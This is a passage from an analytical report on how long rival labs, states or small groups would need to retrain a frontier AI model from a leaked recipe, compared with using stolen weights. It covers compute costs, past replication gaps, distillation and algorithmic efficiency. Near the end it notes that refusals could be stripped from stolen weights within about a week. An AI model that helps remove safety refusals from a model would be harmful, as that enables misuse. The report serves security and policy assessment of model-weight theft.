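Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, may also replace part of the missing skill. They are likely to help most with tasks that have a quick and clear test, such as rewriting a component from a description and checking that it gives the right numbers on a few chips. They should help least where testing is slow or expensive, because an agent cannot find a fault that appears only on 100,000 chips without access to that many. An agent may also be no better than a human newcomer at telling whether a reinforcement-learning task rewards the right behaviour. Well-resourced rivals can use the same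 agents, but the agents probably shorten the delay most for small teams with little experience.

### How many months the missing people cost

A written recipe can convey the architecture, the settings, the order of the training stages and the proportions of the data. The data filters, restart software and scoring programs can be shared as code. Rivals need people mainly to adapt the recipe and code to their own hardware, to recognise early that a run is going wrong, and to judge whether new data and tasks are good.

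OPT-175B gives a rough measure of how much time inexperience can add to the run itself. Meta's run took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the arithmetic required. If a rival lost time at the same rate, the reference run on 200,000 H100s would take about 140 to 160 days instead of 84, a delay of roughly two months or slightly more. This estimate counts a few interruptions twice, because the 84 days already allow for some. The delay could also be longer because a cluster of 200,000 chips fails far more often than Meta's cluster of 992, or shorter because restart software is much better than it was in 2021.

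A rival also loses time before the run starts, while it writes and tests the components that the recipe only describes, and during post-training, while it repairs its tasks. No published run shows how long this takes with a leaked recipe. The ranges below are judgements about the extra time for each kind of rival, compared with the original team repeating its own run:

| Rival | What it has | Extra time |
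|---|---|---|
| Has trained several large models | Documents and code | Less than 1 month |
| Has trained several large models | Documents only | 1 to 3 months |
| Has never trained a large model | Documents, code and 5 to 10 experienced recruits | 2 to 4 months |
| Has never trained a large model | Documents only | 6 to 12 months |

The estimate in the bottom row is the least certain. It includes about two months for extra interruptions during the run and at least four months for building the training software, the data and the reinforcement-learning tasks. It also assumes that the rival does not have to abandon a run near the end. The estimate could easily be too low for a first attempt at the scale of Grok 4, but it could be too high for a government that can assign hundreds of good engineers to the work, or for a rival that learns on a smaller model first.

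A newcomer that has to wait six months for a cluster could do much of the work of filling gaps in the recipe while it waits, and might then be delayed only by large-scale faults. For a developer with an idle cluster, every week its engineers spend filling those gaps delays the copy by a week.

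## How long have rivals taken to match a frontier model in practice?

A leading developer that has the documents but not the code would need roughly four to nine months to retrain the reference model, counting both the time to fill gaps in the recipe and the time to train on 200,000 H100s. There is no public record of a company retraining a model of that size from someone else's recipe, so past cases are only loose comparisons. Rivals without a complete recipe have taken between four months and two years to match a leading model. In 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on most measures.

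### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and main settings in May 2020 but kept the weights private, so its competitors were roughly in the position of a rival with part of a recipe. In 2022 Ben Cottier, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced who had built comparable models and when. He counted a model as a replication if someone had trained it from scratch with GPT-3's architecture and it scored within 2% of GPT-3 on the same benchmarks.

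He found only one deliberate attempt that succeeded, Meta's OPT-175B, which came out 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. His cost estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets, show how much cheaper the copy was:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute for the whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
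| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's run used more FLOP than OpenAI's, 4.3e23 against 3.1e23. The saving came mainly from newer chips, which Meta also kept busier.

Training took two of the 23 months. About 17 months passed between the GPT-3 paper and the start of Meta's run, and almost four more between the end of the run and publication. Meta probably did not decide to copy GPT-3 immediately, so 17 months is an upper limit on its preparation time.

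DeepMind was much faster. By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, it had a better model called Gopher, though it did not publish it for another year. But DeepMind did not start from nothing in May 2020. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether this was due to inside information, the published paper or the excitement around it.

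He also identified nine other models comparable to GPT-3, the first from May 2021. None seems to have been an attempt to copy it, but they show which organisations could have done so.

The other explicit attempt failed for lack of computing power. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, only reached GPT-NeoX-20B, which used about a sixth of GPT-3's FLOP and performed significantly worse. Cottier concluded that a developer can slow the spread of a model considerably if training is expensive and the developer doesn't release the weights. Otherwise, it has to rely more on keeping its methods secret. Image generators support this conclusion. Stable Diffusion took about as much computation as GPT-NeoX-20B, on newer chips, and Cottier estimated that it cost roughly a thirty-sixth as much as GPT-3. Small organisations matched OpenAI's DALL-E 2 far sooner than anyone openly matched GPT-3.

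The 23-month figure could be too low or too high. OPT-175B only just met the 2% threshold, averaged over 14 benchmarks, and in January 2023 Cottier added a note that its overall capability was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3's. By a stricter standard, the replication took longer or had not happened yet. Companies may also have matched GPT-3 without announcing it. One reader of the study guessed that Anthropic, which employed people who had built GPT-3, had done so by mid-2021, when the company was about six months old. That guess fits the evidence that experienced staff shorten the work.

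### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. The full version of o1 came out in early December, less than seven weeks before R1.

DeepSeek used outputs from the R1 series to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released in late December 2024, so some working version of R1 existed within about three and a half months of the o1 preview.

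DeepSeek knew from the preview that a language model could do much better on hard problems if it learned to work through them before answering. OpenAI had not published its training process, so DeepSeek had to find its own method and tasks. But it already had a strong team, DeepSeek-V3 to build on, and its own reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4e24 FLOP for R1 and, speculatively, 4e25 for o1. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 accounts for about 3.3e24 of R1's total, so turning V3 into a reasoning model took only about a fifth as much compute. The four months are therefore the time DeepSeek needed to add reasoning to a model it was already building. A rival that had to start with pretraining on the scale of the reference run would have taken longer.

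Several other developers released reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as another example of fast copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

Whether R1 matched o1 depends on the standard. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, an updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2 and o1 scores 142.8, a difference well within the margin of error. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but equal scores need not mean equal usefulness. They consider Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 the first open models capable of much of the coding work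 that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

### The gap in 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time since then was that day's gap, and the four-month figure is the average of the daily gaps.

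ECI scores are uncertain, so the word "significantly" matters here. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead at least 5% of the time. This is a generous test, since a model that loses nine comparisons out of ten still passes. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the average gap grows to six months.

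Under the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5).

The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This is another reason to think four months is on the low side.

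Epoch AI gives two more reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and a model without enough public results gets no score. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Faults at the outside companies that run open models for private tests may explain part of that difference.

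#### Cyber tasks

The latest estimate for hacking ability is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar gap, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

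*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the institute's own tests to estimate the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each of which a model could attempt five times. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

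The upper end of the range comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because AISI has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long task.

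CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also compared GLM-5.2 with American models on general and cyber tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, one analyst, yaroslavvb (2026), counted back from GLM-5.2 to the first closed model with an equal or higher score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model it matched | Gap in months |
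|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI's tests overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |

The choice of test alone can double the measured gap. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall, while Epoch AI's two studies, done months apart with different methods, show the opposite. The gap can disappear on a single benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at developing exploits.

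All of these figures measure how long ago frontier models were at the level open models have now reached, so they can't show how long open models will take to match today's frontier. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat jumps of that size.

### What the gaps imply for a rival with the recipe

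Open developers have to run experiments to work out their own designs. A rival with the full recipe could skip most of those experiments, so in this respect the measured gaps overstate the time it would need. The gaps also include followers' delays in publishing, such as Meta's four months with OPT-175B and DeepMind's year with Gopher. A rival that wanted the copy only for its own use would not have these delays.

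Most of the other differences make the gaps too short as estimates of retraining time. Followers usually have work under way when the model they are chasing comes out, so the gap leaves out the time they had already spent. DeepSeek had its base model almost ready when it needed one for R1. Z.ai did no new pretraining for GLM-5.3, which came two months after GLM-5.2. Noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". A rival following a recipe for a new, larger model would have to start pretraining from scratch, unless the recipe happened to fit a model it already had.

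Followers also train much smaller models. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about a month on 10,000 H100s at a utilisation of 0.35, while the reference run would take more than four and a half years. The clearest example is Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4. It scores 148.2 on ECI, slightly above Grok 4's 147.4. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8e24 FLOP, about an eighty-sixth of the figure for Grok 4. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size, but the difference would still be wide even if the estimate were far off. Moonshot matched the score with a different model that took far less compute to train, which is little evidence of how long it would have needed to retrain Grok 4.

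Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, also shortens the measured gaps. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and thinks distillation might cut the computation needed several-fold. A rival with the recipe for a released model could use distillation too, but one that had stolen the recipe for an unreleased model could not query that model, and so would take longer than the gaps suggest.

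The effect of leaks is harder to estimate. Staff move between companies, and some followers may already have known parts of the recipes they were competing against. If so, that knowledge has already shortened the measured gaps, and having the full recipe would save these followers less time than it would save a rival who knew none of it. Cottier was 80% confident that followers in his cases had most often relied on open publication, replication and incremental research rather than theft. Nobody has a comparable estimate for 2026 models.

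Release dates can also understate the retraining lag, because a closed developer finishes training a model some time before customers see it. If the recipe leaks on the day training ends and the developer then spends two months testing, a copy that takes six months to make will appear only four months after the launch.

Finally, the measured gap is based on the best open model from many companies. A single rival would usually do worse, so the gap again understates how long that rival would take to catch up.

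These errors partly cancel, but there is no good way to calculate the net effect. The firmest conclusion is that matching a model takes at least as long as a new training run. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood all of a closed model's innovations on its release day would still need to launch one, which might take three months. Post-training would add to that if the three months don't cover it, as would whatever the recipe leaves out. The calculated four to nine months for an experienced developer fits both this minimum and the measured gaps, but the match with the gaps is partly a coincidence because the followers were doing a different and smaller job.

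The gaps show how long a retrained copy would stay ahead of models that anyone can download. The Huawei cluster at Horinger, for example, would need seven to sixteen months for the reference run. If open developers keep matching closed models within four to seven months, a rival relying on that cluster could probably download an open model with similar test scores before its own run ended. The rival would then have a reason to continue only if it needed abilities that the tests don't measure, or if the original model was well ahead of the trend.

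## Does the computation needed fall while a rival waits?

The computation needed stays the same for a rival that follows the recipe exactly, and only better chips can make its run cheaper. A rival that would accept a different model with the same abilities can use newer methods that need less computation. Estimates of how fast the requirement falls range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, which would cut the reference run's 5e26 FLOP to between 1.7e26 and 8e24 after one year. The highest estimates overstate the saving because they leave out much of the work that reduces the computation needed to train later models.

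### What gets more efficient

Researchers call this trend algorithmic efficiency. If better methods let a developer reach last year's test score with half the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The name is slightly misleading, because better data also count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs are too similar to explain a gain that large, and most of it may come from training text that was filtered, carefully mixed or written by AI.

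A rival trying to match an existing model benefits from catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed to reach a score falls after some model has first reached it. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress among the best new models, because the first model to reach a score can help train later ones.

### Three estimates of the rate

The best-known estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy falls about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted two standard sets of text. The computation needed halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall each year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). The study covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it is a poor guide to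 2026.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for prices. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. When the researchers looked only at open models and allowed for cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold annual fall to algorithms. These are prices for using a model, though, not for training it.

In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold a year. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, which runs from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5, and assumed that a model's score depends on its training computation like this:

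Capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Three generations of Llama, with four models each, gave an average of 0.168. Using that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly reduction in computation at a fixed score is therefore:

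e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold reduction a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold reduction, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range is from no reduction to fiftyfold, so after a year the reference run could need anywhere from 1e25 to 5e26 FLOP.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It uses a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI listed the models that had reached that score with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line. It fell 57-fold a year in an average that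 gave more weight to the scores MIRI trusted most, and MIRI rounded this figure to 60.

This table applies each rate to the reference run over one year. The chip counts assume a 90-day run at a utilisation of 0.35. The costs start from the middle estimate of $1.3 billion and assume that each dollar also buys 1.35 times as much chip performance.

| Source of the rate | Yearly reduction | FLOP | H100s | Compute cost |
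|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, no new methods | None | 5e26 | 186,000 | $960 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.7e26 | 62,000 | $320 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 8e25 | 31,000 | $160 million |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3e25 | 12,000 | $60 million |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 8e24 | 3,100 | $16 million |

MIRI's individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores about a week later with far less computation. The difference arose because xAI had used a lot of computation for the result it got, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week.

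Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the sixfold estimate, at first thought that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B explained most of MIRI's result. MIRI removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold, though the average dropped to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the method was likely to overestimate, because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and because reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. His forecast for the following year came to about 13-fold on MIRI's measure, against MIRI's own forecast of 20-fold, which had an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

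Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show costs shifting from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests with about a tenth of the training computation. But it cost more to run because it generated many more tokens per answer.

### What makes later models cheap

These rates include only the computation for the final training run. Before that run, the developer of a small, efficient model used compute on research to find the design, and may have trained larger models to write its training data or grade its answers.

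At MIRI's median rate, the compute cost of the reference run would fall from $1.3 billion to about $80 million after a year, even if chip prices stayed the same. If the final run took 10% to 23% of research compute, as it did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole project would cost roughly $360 million to $850 million. That would save between a third and nearly three quarters of the cost of running the old recipe, compared with 94% if only the final run is counted.

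Larger predecessors can matter even more. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took 3% as much computation to train. That 3% leaves out the training of BERT, which DistilBERT required. In a 2024 post that Willison reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expected models to get larger before they could get smaller, because the larger ones have to help turn raw text into better training data.

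This is why the two December estimates treat distilled models differently. Ho and colleagues left them out of the main calculation, though including them changed the result only from sixfold to fivefold. MIRI included them, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones. MIRI's choice suits a rival that can buy access to a model as good as the one it wants. If the target is an unreleased model that is better than any on sale, the rival has no equally good model to distill from, and a rate that includes distillation is too high.

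### What the recipe already includes

A leading developer's recipe already includes the efficiency gains the developer had made by the time it fixed the design, even unpublished ones, so a rival can't apply them again. If the developer fixed its design in January and the recipe leaked in July, only six months of later progress could reduce the computation needed. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that progress would lower the reference run to 2.9e26 FLOP, and at sixfold a year to 2.0e26. These figures assume that the rival learns of every improvement, but leading developers keep many of theirs secret.

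Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, which it replaced. To reach the same accuracy, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in experiments at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3e16. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models, that one change accounts for 72% of the measured gain, in logarithmic terms. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. Any recent recipe already includes both improvements. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP and the result is extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. But if progress comes mainly from rare changes of this kind, a rival that waits a year could gain a great deal or almost nothing.

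An inefficient recipe is an exception, because a rival can improve on it without waiting. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. A rival with Grok 4's recipe might therefore do better to take some of its ideas and train a smaller model. But it would then no longer know that the whole design works at full size, which is the main advantage of having a recipe, and it would have to run some experiments of its own.

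### When waiting pays

Chips improve more slowly than algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for machine-learning chips, a rise of about 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a faster recent rate of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) for the chips companies bought between early 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, the run in the original recipe would cost about $870 million after a year, not $960 million. These figures are based on purchase prices, and a rival that rents may save less while demand for chips exceeds supply.

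A rival can sometimes finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms, even on a cluster it already has. As with better chips, waiting brings the finish forward only if the run would take more than 1 ÷ ln r years today, where r is the factor by which the computation needed falls each year. The last column shows the cluster on which the reference run takes exactly that long, at a utilisation of 0.35.

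| Yearly reduction | Waiting helps if the run would take more than | Cluster size at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 332 days | 50,000 H100s |
| 6-fold | 204 days | 82,000 H100s |
| 16-fold | 132 days | 127,000 H100s |
| 60-fold | 89 days | 188,000 H100s |

At any of these rates, a rival with 200,000 H100s would finish soonest by starting at once. One with 50,000 would gain little by waiting. If the computation needed fell sixfold a year, it would do best to wait just over three months, and would finish after 305 days, including the wait, instead of 334.

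Waiting could save a small rival a lot of time. On 10,000 H100s, the original run would take about four and a half years. If the computation needed fell sixfold a year, the rival could wait 14 months, train for less than seven months and finish after 21. If it fell threefold a year, the rival would finish after about 29 months. By then, however, it could probably download an open model with similar scores.

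### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation is a third route, besides stealing the weights and retraining from the recipe. In the strict sense, it means training a "student" model on the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so outsiders have to train on that, which contains less information. People now call both methods distillation.

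*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, covers companies that distill a model without its developer's permission. The student model's quality depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the company obtains and how much compute it has for training. The brief also warns that the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safety measures, so the company may have no refusals to remove, unlike someone who steals the weights.

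Anthropic has published the largest known case. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using its Claude models in this way:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |

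Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax distilling its models before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during that period, it says, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. These are accusations against competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls. Distillation also happens outside China. *Distilling The Moat* (DSHR, 2026) cites Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had "partly" used it on OpenAI's models.

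Distillation involves a small amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each would give MiniMax 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on that text once would take about 2.2e22 FLOP. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Kimi K3's output, the text would cost $1.5 million. These figures suggest that most of the chips go into building a student model good enough to learn from the text, though Anthropic argues that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips.

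Anthropic also says that distillation gives competitors powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. This is plausible for particular skills. DSHR observes that the accused companies already had models of their own and needed only the abilities these lacked. The evidence on copying everything a model can do is weaker. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and a set of graduate-level science questions, GPQA:

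| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student model with a fifth of R1's active parameters did almost as well as R1 on MATH but scored nearly a third lower on GPQA. Small students also recall facts poorly, and a student that learns only from examples misses the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which a developer usually needs for reasoning across many kinds of task. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computation needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

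A rival with a recipe might benefit more than these figures suggest. Written recipes tend to leave out the reinforcement-learning tasks and scoring programs, but the rival could pretrain from the recipe and use the original model, or another good one, to fill that gap. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. The rival could not use the original model this way if its developer kept it unreleased or sold it only to selected customers.

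### Whether shortcuts help poorer companies more

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether companies with so much less to spend could make up the difference by being more efficient, and argued that a shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

New algorithms probably favor rich companies, which can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. These companies made most of the biggest discoveries, including the transformer and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a review of past research, which found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Barnett found that small clusters could have produced about half of the innovations he studied, but that half may not include the most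 valuable ones.

Large and small companies both benefit from copying each other's ideas, since researchers move in both directions and large companies read what small ones publish. Large companies may also copy faster. Epoch AI relays a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Distillation is the one shortcut that Epoch AI thinks favours the poorer company, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

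A leaked recipe favours the rival more than ordinary copying does, because the developer learns nothing from the leak. Matching a particular model is also easier than the problem Epoch AI considers, in which the leader keeps improving. A finished model doesn't change, so any gain in efficiency reduces the computation needed to match it, even if the gain helps the leader just as much. A rival with 20,000 H100s would need 836 days to follow the recipe. If distillation cut the computation fivefold, the rival could train a model with broadly similar abilities in 167 days.

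## How far behind stolen weights does retraining leave each kind of rival?

A frontier laboratory with its own large cluster and a written recipe would need about four to nine months to retrain the reference model. A rich company that had to find chips first would need about nine to 20 months, and a state limited to its own slower chips would need about nine to 22. A small group could not finish the run in any useful time. With stolen weights and the code to run them, all four could be using the model within a few weeks. The retraining times are calculated from the compute, chip and staffing figures given earlier, not taken from published estimates, so any error in those figures carries over.

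### Adding up the delay

The retraining lag can be written as a sum:

Lag = the longer of (hardware wait, preparation) + pretraining + post-training and testing

Preparation covers filling the gaps in the recipe, writing the training software and collecting data. A rival can do this while it waits for chips, so only the longer of the two delays counts. The remaining stages have to happen in sequence. Post-training and testing are counted together, with a two-month minimum based on SpaceXAI's eight or nine weeks.

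The formula also ignores the fact that some preparation can overlap with pretraining. A laboratory that did six weeks of its preparation during pretraining would finish six weeks sooner. The formula assumes that the rival never has to abandon a run and start again, so its totals are too low for an unlucky or inexperienced rival.

In the table, each rival has the documents but not the training code, and half of the reference run's 5e26 FLOP go to reinforcement learning. The low values assume a utilisation of 0.35 throughout. The high values assume 0.10 in reinforcement learning for the first two rivals and 0.15 in both stages for the state. Times are in months unless marked otherwise.

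| Rival | Hardware wait | Preparation | Pretraining | Post-training and testing | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory, 200,000 H100s | Up to 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.4 | 2 to 4.8 | 4 to 9 |
| Rich newcomer, 200,000 rented H100s | 1 to 12 | 4 to 10 | 3.4 | 2 to 4.8 | 9 to 20 |
| State, domestic chips worth 81,000 H100s | Up to 1 | 2 to 6 | 3.4 to 7.9 | 3.4 to 7.9 | 9 to 22 |
| Small group, 1,000 H100s | Up to 1 | 4 to 10 | 23 years | 23 years | 46 years |

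Each total adds up either the low values for every stage or the high ones. A rival is unlikely to be lucky or unlucky at every stage, so its lag would probably fall between the low and high totals.

#### A frontier laboratory with its own cluster

This rival has trained several large models and only needs to clear other work off its chips. If it had the training code as well as the documents, its preparation would take less than a month and its lag would be about three to seven months. A larger cluster would help less than its size suggests, because preparation and much of post-training would take as long as before. With 400,000 H100s, the lag would still be about four to six months.

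#### A rich company that has to rent or build

The newcomer has money but has never trained a large model, so its pretraining time includes two months for extra interruptions. The low estimate of its wait for hardware assumes a deal as quick as Anthropic's for Colossus 1, and the high estimate assumes a reservation in an unfinished data centre. If it instead built its own site in two years, the lag would be 29 to 32 months.

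Stolen code and a few experienced recruits would cut the low total from nine months to about five. They would cut the high total by at most two months, because a company that waits a year for chips has plenty of time to prepare.

#### A state limited to domestic chips

This rival is a state with a cluster the size of Huawei's at Horinger, and its government can order the owner to hand it over within weeks. Its engineers have trained large models before. The preparation time includes a guess of one to three months for rewriting the training software for Huawei chips. If reinforcement learning ran at a utilisation of 0.10 instead of 0.15, the high total would be four months longer.

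Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would cut the lag to about six to 15 months. A state that could also rent Nvidia chips abroad might do as well as either of the first two rivals.

#### A small group

Renting 1,000 H100s costs $13 million to $26 million a year, which is a lot for a university laboratory or a criminal group. At that scale, the reference run would take about 46 years. The group could finish sooner by waiting for more efficient methods and then training a different model with the same abilities. If the computation needed fell sixfold a year, it could finish in about three years, and if it fell threefold, in about four and a half. Both estimates assume that efficiency improves at a constant rate and that the group learns of every improvement.

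#### What moves each total most

The next table changes one assumption for each rival and leaves the rest at their low values.

| Rival | Assumption with the largest effect | Change | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Utilisation in reinforcement learning | From 0.35 to 0.10 | From 4 to 7 months |
| Rich newcomer | Hardware wait | From 1 to 12 months | From 9 to 17 months |
| State with domestic chips | Utilisation in both stages | From 0.35 to 0.15 | From 9 to 18 months |
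| Small group | Number of H100s | From 1,000 to 10,000 | From 46 to 5 years |

The lag grows with the size of the target model for every rival. For a model that took 1.3e27 FLOP to train, the forum guess for the largest closed models of 2026, the lag would be about 8 to 19 months for the laboratory, 13 to 30 for the newcomer and 20 to 47 for the state. A 1e26 FLOP model would still take the laboratory three to five months.

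### The same rivals with stolen weights

Any of the four rivals can rent the 32 H100s that a 1.5-terabyte model needs. If it has working inference code, it would have the model running within days. Removing the refusals takes longer on so few chips, but probably less than a week.

| Rival | Time to use stolen weights, with code | Retraining lag |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Days | 4 to 9 months |
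| Rich newcomer | Days to 2 weeks | 9 to 20 months |
| State with domestic chips | Days on Nvidia chips, 1 to 4 weeks on its own | 9 to 22 months |
| Small group | 1 to 4 weeks | 46 years, or 3 to 4.5 with better methods |

The times in the middle column are judgements, and they start when the file arrives. Copying it might take a cautious thief another month. Without the inference code, stealing the weights would have a much smaller advantage over retraining.

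Rivals with the same stolen weights would still differ in how many copies of the model they could run. At 32 chips per copy, the laboratory's 200,000 H100s could run about 6,000 copies, and the small group's 1,000 could run about 30. Thirty copies are enough for a small group to misuse the model, but far too few to compete with the developer for customers or to do research on the scale that thousands of copies would allow.

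### How much ground a rival loses

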